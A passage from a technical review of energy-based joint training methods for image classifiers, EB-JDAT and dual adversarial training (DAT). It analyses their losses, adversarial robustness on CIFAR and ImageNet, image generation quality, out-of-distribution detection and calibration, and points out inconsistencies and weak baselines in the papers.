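The formula uses marginal energy, while the search raises joint energy. Jiang and colleagues justify the formula on the grounds that attacked images lie in regions of low density and high energy. That fits the joint energies they plot, but Mirza and colleagues found that PGD lowered the marginal energy, so closing a gap in one energy does not necessarily close it in the other.

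The loss also raises a question about what is new. A standard classifier takes one image at a time, so E(x̃|x) is presumably just E(x̃). If the cross-entropy uses only attacked images, the three terms with equal weights add up to

[E(x) − E(x̂)] + [E(x̃) − E(x)] + [E(x̃,y) − E(x̃)] = E(x̃,y) − E(x̂)

This is exactly JEAT's loss. Jiang and colleagues attribute their better results to modelling clean and attacked images together, but if this reading is right, the improvement must come from other changes, such as the longer search or the newer JEM recipes.

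The paper's printed gradient for the middle term has the opposite sign from the one its objective implies. With the same sign convention as the JEM term, this gradient would lower the energy of clean images and raise that of attacked ones. The loss would then differ from JEAT's, but it would push the two marginal energies apart instead of bringing them together. The released code should show which version produced the results.

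### The energy gaps

Jiang and colleagues measured how much PGD-20 changes the energy of each CIFAR-10 image, apparently using joint energy.

| Model | Mean energy gap | Variance | Accuracy under PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 10.18 | 3.27 | 0.06% |
| Original JEM | 5.93 | 7.30 | 7.28% |
| SADA-JEM | 2.66 | 3.83 | 43.64% |
| Standard adversarial training | 1.46 | 0.83 | 55.08% |
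| TRADES | 1.01 | 0.45 | 56.10% |
| EB-JDAT | 0.89 | 0.31 | 66.12% |

The smaller the gap in joint energy, the more robust the model, without exception. We would expect some relationship, because an attack can succeed by lowering the correct logit, which raises the joint energy. But a smaller gap doesn't necessarily make a network more robust, since halving all the logits would halve the gap without changing any predicted class. Differences in the gap also don't correspond closely to differences in robustness. EB-JDAT's gap is only 0.12 smaller than that of TRADES, but its robust accuracy is 10 points higher.

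### Results

The CIFAR-10 comparison below comes from Jiang and colleagues. LAS-AWP had the highest AutoAttack accuracy of the nine adversarial training methods they tested.

| Model | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, L∞ 8/255 | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| SADA-JEM | 96.03% | 29.63% | 17.38 |
| JEAT | 85.16% | 28.43% | 38.24 |
| LAS-AWP | 87.74% | 55.52% | – |
| EB-JDAT on JEM++ | 90.37% | 64.61% | 39.67 |
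| EB-JDAT on SADA-JEM | 90.39% | 66.30% | 27.42 |

EB-JDAT is both more accurate and more robust than LAS-AWP in these tests, and it can also generate images. Its robust accuracy is more than double that of SADA-JEM, but its error rate is 9.6%, compared with 4.0% for SADA-JEM, and its FID is 10 points worse. In an earlier version of the abstract, Jiang and colleagues claimed that the method was "effectively resolving the triple trade-off" between accuracy, robustness and generation. In the version published at the computer vision conference CVPR in June 2026, they claim only a new trade-off frontier, which fits the table better.

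On CIFAR-100, EB-JDAT reached 68.35% clean accuracy and 35.63% under AutoAttack, 4.7 points above the best of the same nine methods. On the 100 ImageNet classes at 64 × 64 pixels, the JEM++ version reached 63.02% clean accuracy, 34.50% under PGD and 32.40% under AutoAttack. WEAT, the strongest method in the comparison, had almost the same clean accuracy (61.90%) but only 24.52% under AutoAttack. The paper shows generated images for this dataset but gives no FID.

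The paper's CIFAR-10 figures are inconsistent. The introduction gives 68.76% accuracy under AutoAttack, but the main results list 68.76% for PGD-20 and a three-run average of 66.12% for AutoAttack. The energy-gap table lists 66.12% as the PGD accuracy. The claimed lead of 10.78 points over earlier methods matches 66.30% minus LAS-AWP's 55.52%, so 68.76% is almost certainly the PGD-20 result and the AutoAttack figure is about 66%.

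### Comparison with the public leaderboard

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack and corrects the figures when stronger attacks are found. In April 2026, it listed none of EB-JDAT, JEAT and WEAT, so it provides no independent check on their results. These are its main CIFAR-10 entries for comparison:

| Entry | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
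|---|---|---|---|
| Overall leader, 300 million synthetic images | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Best with EB-JDAT's architecture, 20 million synthetic images | WideResNet-28-10 | 92.16% | 67.73% |
| Best without extra or synthetic images | WideResNet-34-20 | 86.10% | 58.09% |

EB-JDAT is not the most robust classifier on CIFAR-10, even among networks of its own size. On CIFAR-100, the top RobustBench entry had 42.67% accuracy under AutoAttack, 7 points more than EB-JDAT. EB-JDAT's 66.30% on CIFAR-10 would be remarkable for a classifier trained without extra images, since it is 8 points above the best comparable entry.

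Jiang and colleagues report that EB-JDAT is slightly more robust than methods that use synthetic images and needs far less training. However, for one of these methods, Better DM, they use a version trained with 1 million synthetic images, which reaches 63.35% robust accuracy. RobustBench lists a version with 20 million that reaches 67.31%. They estimate that the smaller version takes 1,438 GPU hours to train, apparently assuming that each epoch covers all the synthetic images. If an epoch instead covers 50,000 images, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, the estimate falls to about 72 hours, close to EB-JDAT's 67.

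Some of their adversarial training baselines may also be weak. AWP, for example, reaches 51.90% in their table, while RobustBench lists it at 56.17% with a slightly deeper network.

### Whether AutoAttack is enough

Jiang and colleagues ran PGD-20 and AutoAttack without adapting either to EB-JDAT. Even AutoAttack can overestimate robustness. The robust accuracy of one defence on RobustBench fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when it was tested with adversarial examples created on a different network. Another defence's fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when the attack was run with more restarts.

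EB-JDAT deserves similar tests because it is designed to flatten the energy around training images. If it also flattens the loss there, gradient-based attacks may fail to find adversarial examples that exist, a problem called gradient masking. Related methods have had this problem. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) finds that TRADES sometimes appears more robust than it is. The paper compares this with logit pairing, an earlier defence that matched the logits of clean and attacked images. Researchers abandoned logit pairing after its robustness proved unreliable.

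For the JEM++ version, accuracy falls only from 64.88% under PGD-20 to 64.78% under AutoAttack, whereas most of the adversarial training baselines lose several points. Either PGD-20 already finds nearly every adversarial example, or both attacks miss the same ones, and the published figures are not enough to tell which. Testing the network on adversarial examples made for an ordinary adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 would help distinguish these explanations and take little compute.

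### Where the robustness comes from

In an ablation on CIFAR-10, Jiang and colleagues removed the energy terms from the JEM++ version. The "JEM term" and "Gap term" columns show each term's weight in the loss, and cross-entropy always has weight 1.

| JEM term | Gap term | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | FID | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.95% | 62.96% | 173.53 | Epoch 41 |
| 0 | 1 | 89.84% | 64.69% | 42.57 | None |
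| 1 | 0.5 | 90.39% | 64.09% | 40.12 | None |
| 1 | 1 | 90.37% | 64.61% | 39.67 | None |

Without either energy term, EB-JDAT's network already has 62.96% accuracy under AutoAttack, 7.4 points above LAS-AWP. The full method adds 1.7 points, so around four fifths of its lead over LAS-AWP does not come from the energy terms.

Jiang and colleagues describe the version that reached 62.96% as standard adversarial training, but it is almost 5 points more robust than the best RobustBench entry without extra data, which uses a larger network. It also collapsed at epoch 41, although Wang and colleagues note that adversarial training is generally more stable than JEM training. The setup probably differs importantly from standard adversarial training. It may have kept the energy-based search for attacked images, and the full algorithm can update the weights several times per batch. Alternatively, the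 robustness may be overestimated in every row. An independent run of this simplest version, with stronger attacks, would be more informative than another test of the full method.

Adding the gap term prevented the collapse and improved generation, reducing the FID from 173.53 to 42.57, though part of that reduction may come from comparing a collapsed run with complete ones.

The JEM term, which trains p(x) with SGLD samples, has much smaller effects. It raised clean accuracy by 0.5 points and improved the FID by 2.9, while robust accuracy fell by 0.08 points, well within the variation between runs. The model could thus generate images about as well as the original JEM without SGLD samples in training. Yin and colleagues also dropped SGLD from training and generated the samples for the density term by adversarial search.

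## Replacing the sampler with adversarial search, up to ImageNet

Yin and colleagues presented dual adversarial training (DAT) at ICLR in 2026. Unlike Jiang and colleagues' EB-JDAT, DAT trains a classifier as a joint energy-based model without SGLD. It generates the samples for the density term with a gradient search like the one an attacker uses. DAT works on ImageNet photographs at 256 × 256 pixels, and Yin and colleagues saw no divergence in repeated runs. However, its objective does not yield a density over the inputs, because at the theoretical optimum every real image has the same marginal energy.

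### Searching from unrelated photographs

DAT's density term comes from AT-EBM, an image generator that Yin, Li and Rohde described in *Learning Energy-Based Models With Adversarial Training* (2022). Its network has no classes. It returns a single energy E(x), which a sigmoid function converts into the probability that x is a real training image:

D(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(E(x)))

An energy of 0 corresponds to a probability of ½, and lower energies correspond to higher probabilities.

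The network learns by comparing real images with artificial ones. To make an artificial image, AT-EBM takes a photograph from an unrelated collection and repeatedly lowers its energy:

x_next = x − η · ∇_x E(x) / ‖∇_x E(x)‖

This is PGD with no explicit limit on the total change. Dividing by the gradient's length makes every step equally long, so 25 steps of 0.1 can move an image by at most 2.5 in L2 norm, however steep the energy becomes. SGLD steps grow with the slope, so samples can suddenly move much further when the energy steepens during training. Yin, Li and Rohde consider this a possible cause of SGLD's instability.

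The search adds no noise, so it cannot escape a local energy minimum, and the variety in its results has to come from the starting images. In a two-dimensional test with real data drawn from a Gaussian, training removed the false low-energy regions when the starting points covered the whole area. When all the starting points lay in one corner, some false regions survived because no search reached them. For CIFAR-10, the search therefore started from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large and varied collection of small photographs.

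AT-EBM reached an FID of about 13.2 on CIFAR-10. Yin, Li and Rohde also trained separate models on faces, cats and churches at 256 × 256 pixels, and reached an FID of about 19 on faces. Adversarial search had therefore worked at this image size before DAT, but only for one kind of image at a time and without a classifier.

### A loss that damps runaway energies

With x for a real image and x̂ for an artificial one, AT-EBM minimises the binary cross-entropy

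−log D(x) − log(1 − D(x̂))

The gradient of this loss with respect to the network's weights is

(1 − D(x)) · ∇E(x) − D(x̂) · ∇E(x̂)

The energy term of a JEM has the same gradient without the factors 1 − D(x) and D(x̂). Both factors lie between 0 and 1. The first shrinks towards 0 when a real image already has very low energy, and the second when an artificial image already has very high energy.

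This addresses the failure Knopov recorded in the original JEM, where the samples' average energy rose to between 37 and 38 while the loss kept pushing it up. At an energy of 37, D(x̂) is about 10⁻¹⁶, so the sample would have almost no influence on the weights, even with a gradient of 75,000.

The factors damp only energies that are already extreme in the direction training pushes them, although Yin and colleagues describe them as damping extreme energies in general. An artificial image with an energy of −37 keeps almost its full weight. This is useful because training has to raise that energy, but it means the factors don't limit every large gradient. The loss also can't fall below zero, unlike a JEM's energy difference.

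### Adding the classes

DAT replaces AT-EBM's single energy with the marginal energy of an ordinary classifier. If S is the sum of the exponentials of the logits, D(x) is now S/(1 + S). The full loss is

cross-entropy(x_adv, y) − log D(x) − log(1 − D(x̂))

Here x_adv is a training image that PGD has altered to make the classifier fail. The change has an L2 norm of at most 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and at most 3.0 on ImageNet. The artificial image x̂ comes from a separate search that starts from an unrelated photograph and has no such limit.

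DAT makes x̂ by picking a class at random and raising only that class's logit, but the loss uses the marginal energy of x̂. Yin and colleagues found that searching directly on the marginal energy often diverged. Grathwohl and colleagues had tried class-by-class sampling with SGLD and rejected it because it lowered the JEM's accuracy by 1.7 points. Yin and colleagues suggest that class-by-class sampling works better in DAT because the classifier already has strong representations of each class, which may help the samples cover the data more fully.

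Adversarial training of the class term also keeps the density term stable. AT-EBM needed the R1 penalty, which penalizes steep slopes of the energy at real images. DAT drops this penalty because adversarial training already limits how much a small change in the image can alter the logits, and this limit also bounds the slope of each logit. The theorem holds exactly only under conditions such as very small attacks, so Yin and colleagues also measured the slopes while training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The slopes stayed bounded with adversarial training but grew by orders of magnitude with ordinary cross-entropy. Replacing SGLD is therefore not enough by itself to make training stable.

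### Batch normalization and the two stages

*Joint Discriminative-Generative Modeling via Dual Adversarial Training* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the DAT paper, explains why batch normalization interferes with energy training. The artificial images change as the network learns, so the batch statistics drift, and the same image with the same weights has a different energy from one update to the next. With batch normalization, the density loss oscillated and did not converge.

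Yang and Ji had avoided this problem in JEM++ by using more realistic starting points. DAT had the same problem even though it starts from real photographs, so realistic starting points do not always prevent it.

Removing batch normalization from the outset would make it harder to train a good classifier. DAT therefore has two stages:

1. **Classification:** standard adversarial training with batch normalization on and no density term. A downloaded robust classifier can replace this stage.
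2. **Joint training:** the full loss, with the batch statistics frozen at their values from the first stage.

Yin and colleagues also used ConvNeXt, a more recent architecture that has layer normalization instead. Layer normalization computes its statistics separately for each image, so it can stay on throughout.

The second stage is short, taking 26 epochs on CIFAR-10, after 300 epochs of adversarial training, and between 0.39 and 1.09 epochs on ImageNet. The researchers estimate that a joint update on CIFAR-10 needs nearly five times as much computation as an adversarial training update, but that the whole procedure needs only 1.41 times as much as adversarial training alone. For the ConvNeXt model on ImageNet, the second stage took 20 hours on eight AMD MI300 accelerators, not counting the training of the original classifier.

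### Results on CIFAR and ImageNet

The table compares DAT with the adversarially trained classifiers it starts from. "Steps" is the maximum number of search steps used to find artificial images during training. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack, with perturbations limited to an L2 norm of 0.5 for CIFAR and 3.0 for ImageNet.

| Dataset and network | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | FID |
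|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | Standard adversarial | 92.43% | 75.73% | 28.41 |
| | DAT, 40 steps | 91.92% | 75.75% | 9.12 |
| | DAT, 50 steps | 90.72% | 74.65% | 7.57 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10 | Standard adversarial | 72.16% | 47.78% | 23.59 |
| | DAT, 45 steps | 65.76% | 45.94% | 10.73 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Standard adversarial | 64.91% | 39.96% | 15.12 |
| | DAT, 15 steps | 61.31% | 39.96% | 6.87 |
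| ImageNet, WideResNet-50-4 | Standard adversarial | 71.25% | 45.86% | 37.33 |
| | DAT, 30 steps | 64.45% | 45.84% | 6.23 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L | Standard adversarial (L∞) | 78.25% | 33.38% | 44.46 |
| | DAT, 110 steps | 75.78% | 56.40% | 3.29 |

DAT generates far better images than adversarial training alone, but its clean accuracy is lower in every comparison. It is half a point lower on CIFAR-10 and 6.4 points lower on CIFAR-100. Longer searches during training improve the images further but reduce both clean and robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, DAT's FID is about the same as SADA-JEM's 9.41. DAT's clean accuracy is 3.6 points lower than SADA-JEM's, but its robust accuracy is more than twice as high.

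Except for ConvNeXt-L, robust accuracy stays almost the same or falls. The robustness therefore comes from the first stage, which has no density term. DAT doesn't improve resistance to ordinary image damage either. On CIFAR-10, the average error across 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and JPEG compression, is 19.63% for standard adversarial training and 19.84% for DAT with 40 steps.

The large gain for ConvNeXt-L, from 33.38% to 56.40%, comes from a mismatch in the comparison. The developers of the baseline had trained it to resist L∞ attacks of 4/255, and the table shows its accuracy under L2 attacks. DAT switched to L2 attacks in its second stage. Yin and colleagues note the difference in a footnote to their conference slides, and the paper's appendix contains a fairer test, a DAT model trained with L∞ attacks throughout:

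| ConvNeXt-L model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L∞ 4/255 | Robust accuracy, L2 3.0 | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial, L∞ | 78.25% | 59.40% | 33.38% | 44.46 |
| DAT, L∞ | 76.58% | 57.94% | 33.40% | 4.11 |
| DAT, L2 | 75.73% | 51.90% | 56.40% | 3.29 |

When DAT and the baseline are trained with the same kind of attack, DAT is 1.5 points less robust under L∞ attacks and equally robust under L2 attacks. The whole 23-point gain comes from changing the norm. The norm also affects the generated images. The L∞ model produces grainy images with scattered bright pixels, even though its FID is good.

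As an image generator, the L2 model matches VAR-d16 (FID 3.30), which builds images in successively finer versions, and beats the diffusion models ADM-G (4.59) and LDM-4-G (3.60). Stronger generators in the same comparison include the diffusion model DiT-XL/2-G (2.27) and a larger VAR model (1.73). Among hybrids, EGC has a worse FID and much lower robust accuracy than DAT, but it is about 3 points more accurate on clean images.

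### What the density term adds on CIFAR-10

An ablation on CIFAR-10 separates the effect of the density term from that of a change in data augmentation. Like SADA-JEM, DAT uses strongly augmented images for classification and mildly augmented ones for the density term.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial | 92.34% | 75.73% | 33.04 |
| DAT, strong augmentation for both terms | 92.68% | 75.93% | 15.35 |
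| DAT, separate augmentation | 91.86% | 75.66% | 9.07 |

The density term alone halves the FID without lowering accuracy. Clean accuracy rises by 0.34 points, or 34 test images, but the table gives only one figure per setting. The final recipe's slight loss of accuracy appears only with milder augmentation for the density term. Yin and colleagues suggest that the network's features adapt to whatever images the density term uses, which improves generation but can make the features less robust.

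The loss weights also affect the trade-off between accuracy and sample quality. Giving the class term a weight of 1.4 and the density term 0.6 raised clean accuracy to 92.52% but worsened the FID to 10.02. Reversing the weights gave an accuracy of 91.16% and an FID of 8.77.

Better gradients could also help explain a classifier's decisions. A counterfactual explanation changes an image until the classifier assigns it to another class, which shows what changes would alter the decision. On CIFAR-10, DAT reached a confidence of about 0.89 in the new class after a change of size 4 in L2 norm, and the altered images had an FID of 25.53 against real images of that class. RATIO, an adversarially trained classifier without a density term, needed a change of size 8 for the same confidence and had an FID of 43.18. This is a practical benefit of the density term, although FID doesn't measure whether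 the changed features are the ones behind the original decision.

### How reliable the training is

Yin and colleagues repeated the training with five random seeds each on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, and ImageNet with a ResNet-50. None of the 15 runs diverged. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation was only 0.09 points for clean accuracy, 0.07 points for robust accuracy and 0.05 for FID.

This is a clear improvement on the original JEM, which collapsed in all four of Knopov's runs. But even if all three settings are equally reliable, 15 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 18% at the 95% confidence level. The repeated runs also did not include ConvNeXt-L, which produced the best ImageNet results.

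Joint training also differs in length. Knopov's JEMs trained normally for more than 110 epochs before they collapsed, whereas DAT's joint stage lasts 26 epochs on CIFAR-10 and less than one epoch on ImageNet with a ResNet-50. Extending the joint stage to 150 epochs would show whether DAT prevents the collapse or stops before one could occur. DAT doesn't need a longer stage for good results, so the test matters more for explaining its stability than for using the method.

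The claim of no divergence applies to the final recipe, not to adversarial search in general. Training became unstable when batch normalization was enabled or the search used the marginal energy. When Yin and colleagues started the search from noise with the usual batch size of 128, classification temporarily collapsed, and they had to double the batch size.

### Why the optimum is not a density

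An appendix to the DAT paper derives the energies that minimise the loss, assuming the network can represent any function, the data are unlimited and the search always finds the lowest energy. The short argument comes from AT-EBM.

Let m be the highest value of D(x) over all possible images. A perfect search always finds an image with this value, so the artificial images contribute log(1 − m) to the training objective, which is the negative of the loss. Real images contribute at most log m. The total is therefore at most

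log m + log(1 − m)

This is largest at m = ½. Reaching this maximum requires D(x) = ½ for every real image, so each one has a marginal energy of exactly 0. Common and rare images therefore get the same energy. If a dataset contains nine times as many photographs of cats as of dogs, an accurate density must reflect this, but DAT's optimum does not.

DAT is usually described as learning the support of the data, meaning the region where real images occur, and not how densely they fill it. At a marginal energy of 0, the exponentials of the logits add up to 1, so each logit is the logarithm of the class probability. The logits of input A from the first example in this subject would change from 5, 1 and 0 to about −0.02, −4.02 and −5.02, and those of input B would change from 2, −2 and −3 to the same values. The original JEM gives A about 20 times the density of B, but DAT's optimum removes that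 difference if both are real images.

The theorem does not even guarantee that the model learns the support. Outside the support, it requires only that D(x) be at most ½. A network with zero energy for every image, including noise, has D(x) = ½ everywhere, so it would also be optimal even though its density would be uninformative. Replacing an ordinary classifier's logits with the logarithms of its class probabilities produces such a network.

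Real training avoids this solution because the search is limited. If 40 steps are too few to turn an unrelated photograph into a realistic image, the network can still distinguish the search's results from real images and reach a lower loss than at the theorem's optimum. It does this by lowering the energy of real images and raising the energy of the images where the search stops. The useful part of the energy therefore depends on the search being imperfect, much as the original JEM's samples depended on its imperfect sampler.

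Yin and colleagues acknowledge this gap between theory and practice. They suggest that a short search behaves like a sampler, because different starting images lead to different results, and that it captures some variations in density. Their good FIDs show that the generated images are varied, but do not directly test the energies. One could test the claim about density by making some kinds of training image ten times as common as others and checking whether their energies differ accordingly.

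DAT gives up a lot compared with a true density model, but less compared with JEMs trained in practice, because their short chains and weak noise also prevent them from learning an accurate density. Yin, Li and Rohde make this point about AT-EBM, whose images become oversaturated if the search runs for too long, as also happens with short-run EBMs.

### How much comes from the starting photographs

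DAT uses photographs from outside the training set, both for training and for generating images. For CIFAR, they come from 80 Million Tiny Images. For ImageNet, DAT uses photographs from Open Images, 300,000 for training and 50,000 for evaluation, chosen so that their labels don't overlap with ImageNet's classes.

Starting from a real photograph makes generation easier. On CIFAR-10, the best results with 40-step training came from 33 steps of length 0.2, which can move an image by at most 6.6 in L2 norm. If that change is spread evenly over the image, each pixel value shifts by about 30 on the 0-255 brightness scale. Much of the original photograph can therefore remain, and Yin and colleagues say in their slides that traces of its background are still visible.

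The ConvNeXt-L baseline indicates roughly how much the photographs contribute on ImageNet. Yin and colleagues used the number of generation steps that gave each model its best results, which for this baseline was zero. Its FID of 44.46 is therefore the score of unaltered Open Images photographs. DAT's improvement to 3.29 is still very large, but diffusion models start from pure noise, so they have to produce all the detail that DAT's starting images already contain.

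DAT can also start its search from noise instead of photographs. On CIFAR-10 this required up to 105 steps in training, each four times as long as usual. Over three runs, the noise version averaged 92.05% clean accuracy, 75.03% robust accuracy and an FID of 11.98, compared with an FID of 7.57 for the best version that starts from photographs. The slides give an FID of 13.72 for the noise version. DAT can therefore train a stable and robust CIFAR-10 model without outside photographs, but using them improves the generated images. The published results for the noise version cover only CIFAR-10, so they do not show whether DAT would work at ImageNet scale without outside photographs.

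The number of outside photographs matters much less. For a ResNet-50 that generates ImageNet pictures at 224 × 224 pixels, the FID was 6.94 when it was trained with 1,000 outside photographs and 6.64 with 300,000. Random cropping helped with the smaller collection, for which the FID was 8.00 without augmentation.

### OOD detection and the comparison with RATIO

DAT resembles RATIO, a method that Augustin and colleagues introduced in 2020 by combining adversarial training with ACET. With K classes, RATIO minimises

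cross-entropy(x_adv, y) + λ · cross-entropy(x_out, uniform)

The second term comes from ACET, where x_out is the altered outside photograph and every class has a target probability of 1/K. In Augustin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, adding this term to adversarial training with attacks of size 0.5 raised robust accuracy from 70.4% to 73.3% and slightly raised clean accuracy.

Both methods search for adversarial images near out-of-distribution photographs. RATIO trains the logits of these images to be equal but does not constrain their shared value, while DAT lowers the sum of the logits' exponentials but does not constrain the class probabilities. For example, logits of −3, −9 and −9 give an energy of about 3, which correctly marks an image as unfamiliar under DAT, but the top class still has a probability of 0.995, which RATIO would penalise.

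The AUROCs for models trained on CIFAR-10 show the difference. The first figure in each cell is for unaltered unfamiliar images, and the second is for images that an attacker has changed by up to 1.0 in L2 norm to make them look familiar.

| Model and score | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial, confidence | 0.88, 0.64 | 0.96, 0.83 | 0.85, 0.79 |
| RATIO, confidence | 0.92, 0.75 | 0.98, 0.91 | 1.00, 1.00 |
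| DAT, confidence | 0.87, 0.65 | 0.96, 0.83 | 0.89, 0.83 |
| DAT, energy | 0.85, 0.66 | 0.80, 0.60 | 1.00, 1.00 |

RATIO is best overall at detecting out-of-distribution inputs. On photographs, DAT's confidence does about as well as standard adversarial training's, so the density term adds little there. DAT's energy separates noise almost perfectly but is much worse than its confidence on SVHN. The original JEM showed the same pattern. Using RATIO's stronger augmentation for both of DAT's terms did not close its gap with RATIO on photographs, and Yin and colleagues attribute the gap to the methods' different objectives.

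On CIFAR-100, DAT's confidence was less reliable. With unaltered inputs, its AUROC was 0.70 against CIFAR-10 photographs, 0.83 against SVHN and 0.40 against noise, while RATIO's was 0.73, 0.84 and 0.78. Under attack, DAT did better than RATIO on both photographic datasets. Its AUROC was 0.58 against SVHN, where RATIO's was 0.44, and 0.51 against CIFAR-10, where RATIO's was 0.38, though 0.51 is about what guessing would give.

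RATIO's results on CIFAR-100 also vary between papers. Yin and colleagues found it slightly worse than standard adversarial training, whereas Augustin and colleagues reported an average AUROC of 0.87 for RATIO and 0.76 for adversarial training. The two teams used different networks and different sets of unfamiliar images.

The ImageNet comparison does not include RATIO. DAT with a ResNet-50 scored 0.66 against CIFAR-10, 0.88 against SVHN and 0.69 against noise, while standard adversarial training scored 0.72, 0.92 and 0.87. Adding the density term made detection by confidence worse on all three here.

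AT-EBM, which has no classes, detected out-of-distribution images by their energy much better than DAT did, though on narrower data. Yin, Li and Rohde tested their model of celebrity faces on the house numbers in SVHN and measured an AUROC of 0.997, which fell only to 0.993 when an attacker could change each image by up to 7.0 in L2 norm. At a limit of 100 it fell to 0.05, which shows that the attack worked when larger changes were allowed. Telling faces from house numbers is easier than telling ten kinds of object from a hundred others, which may account for much of the difference from DAT.

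### Calibration

Joint training made calibration better on CIFAR-10 and much worse on the other two datasets. The figures below are ECEs without temperature scaling.

| Dataset and network | Standard adversarial | RATIO | DAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.39% | 19.35% | 1.73% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.23% | 4.48% | 18.35% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 9.16% | – | 15.00% (15 steps), 24.64% (30 steps) |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50-4 | 2.66% | – | 20.20% (30 steps), 34.74% (65 steps) |

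Yin and colleagues describe DAT as overconfident on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The WideResNet with 65 search steps classifies 58.78% of ImageNet images correctly, so if it is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence is about 94%. Calibration error grows with the length of the search, and they suggest that improving generation may worsen calibration.

The original JEM showed the opposite pattern, improving most on CIFAR-100 and only slightly on CIFAR-10. A density term therefore doesn't reliably prevent overconfidence, and its effect depends on the training method.

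Temperature scaling might remove much of DAT's calibration error. RATIO's ECE on CIFAR-10 is 19.35% in this comparison, but Augustin and colleagues reported 2.7% to 2.8% after temperature scaling. Their networks were different, so the figures are not directly comparable. Fitting one temperature to each ImageNet model would take little computation and would show whether longer searches damage the ranking of predictions by confidence or only inflate confidence in all of them.
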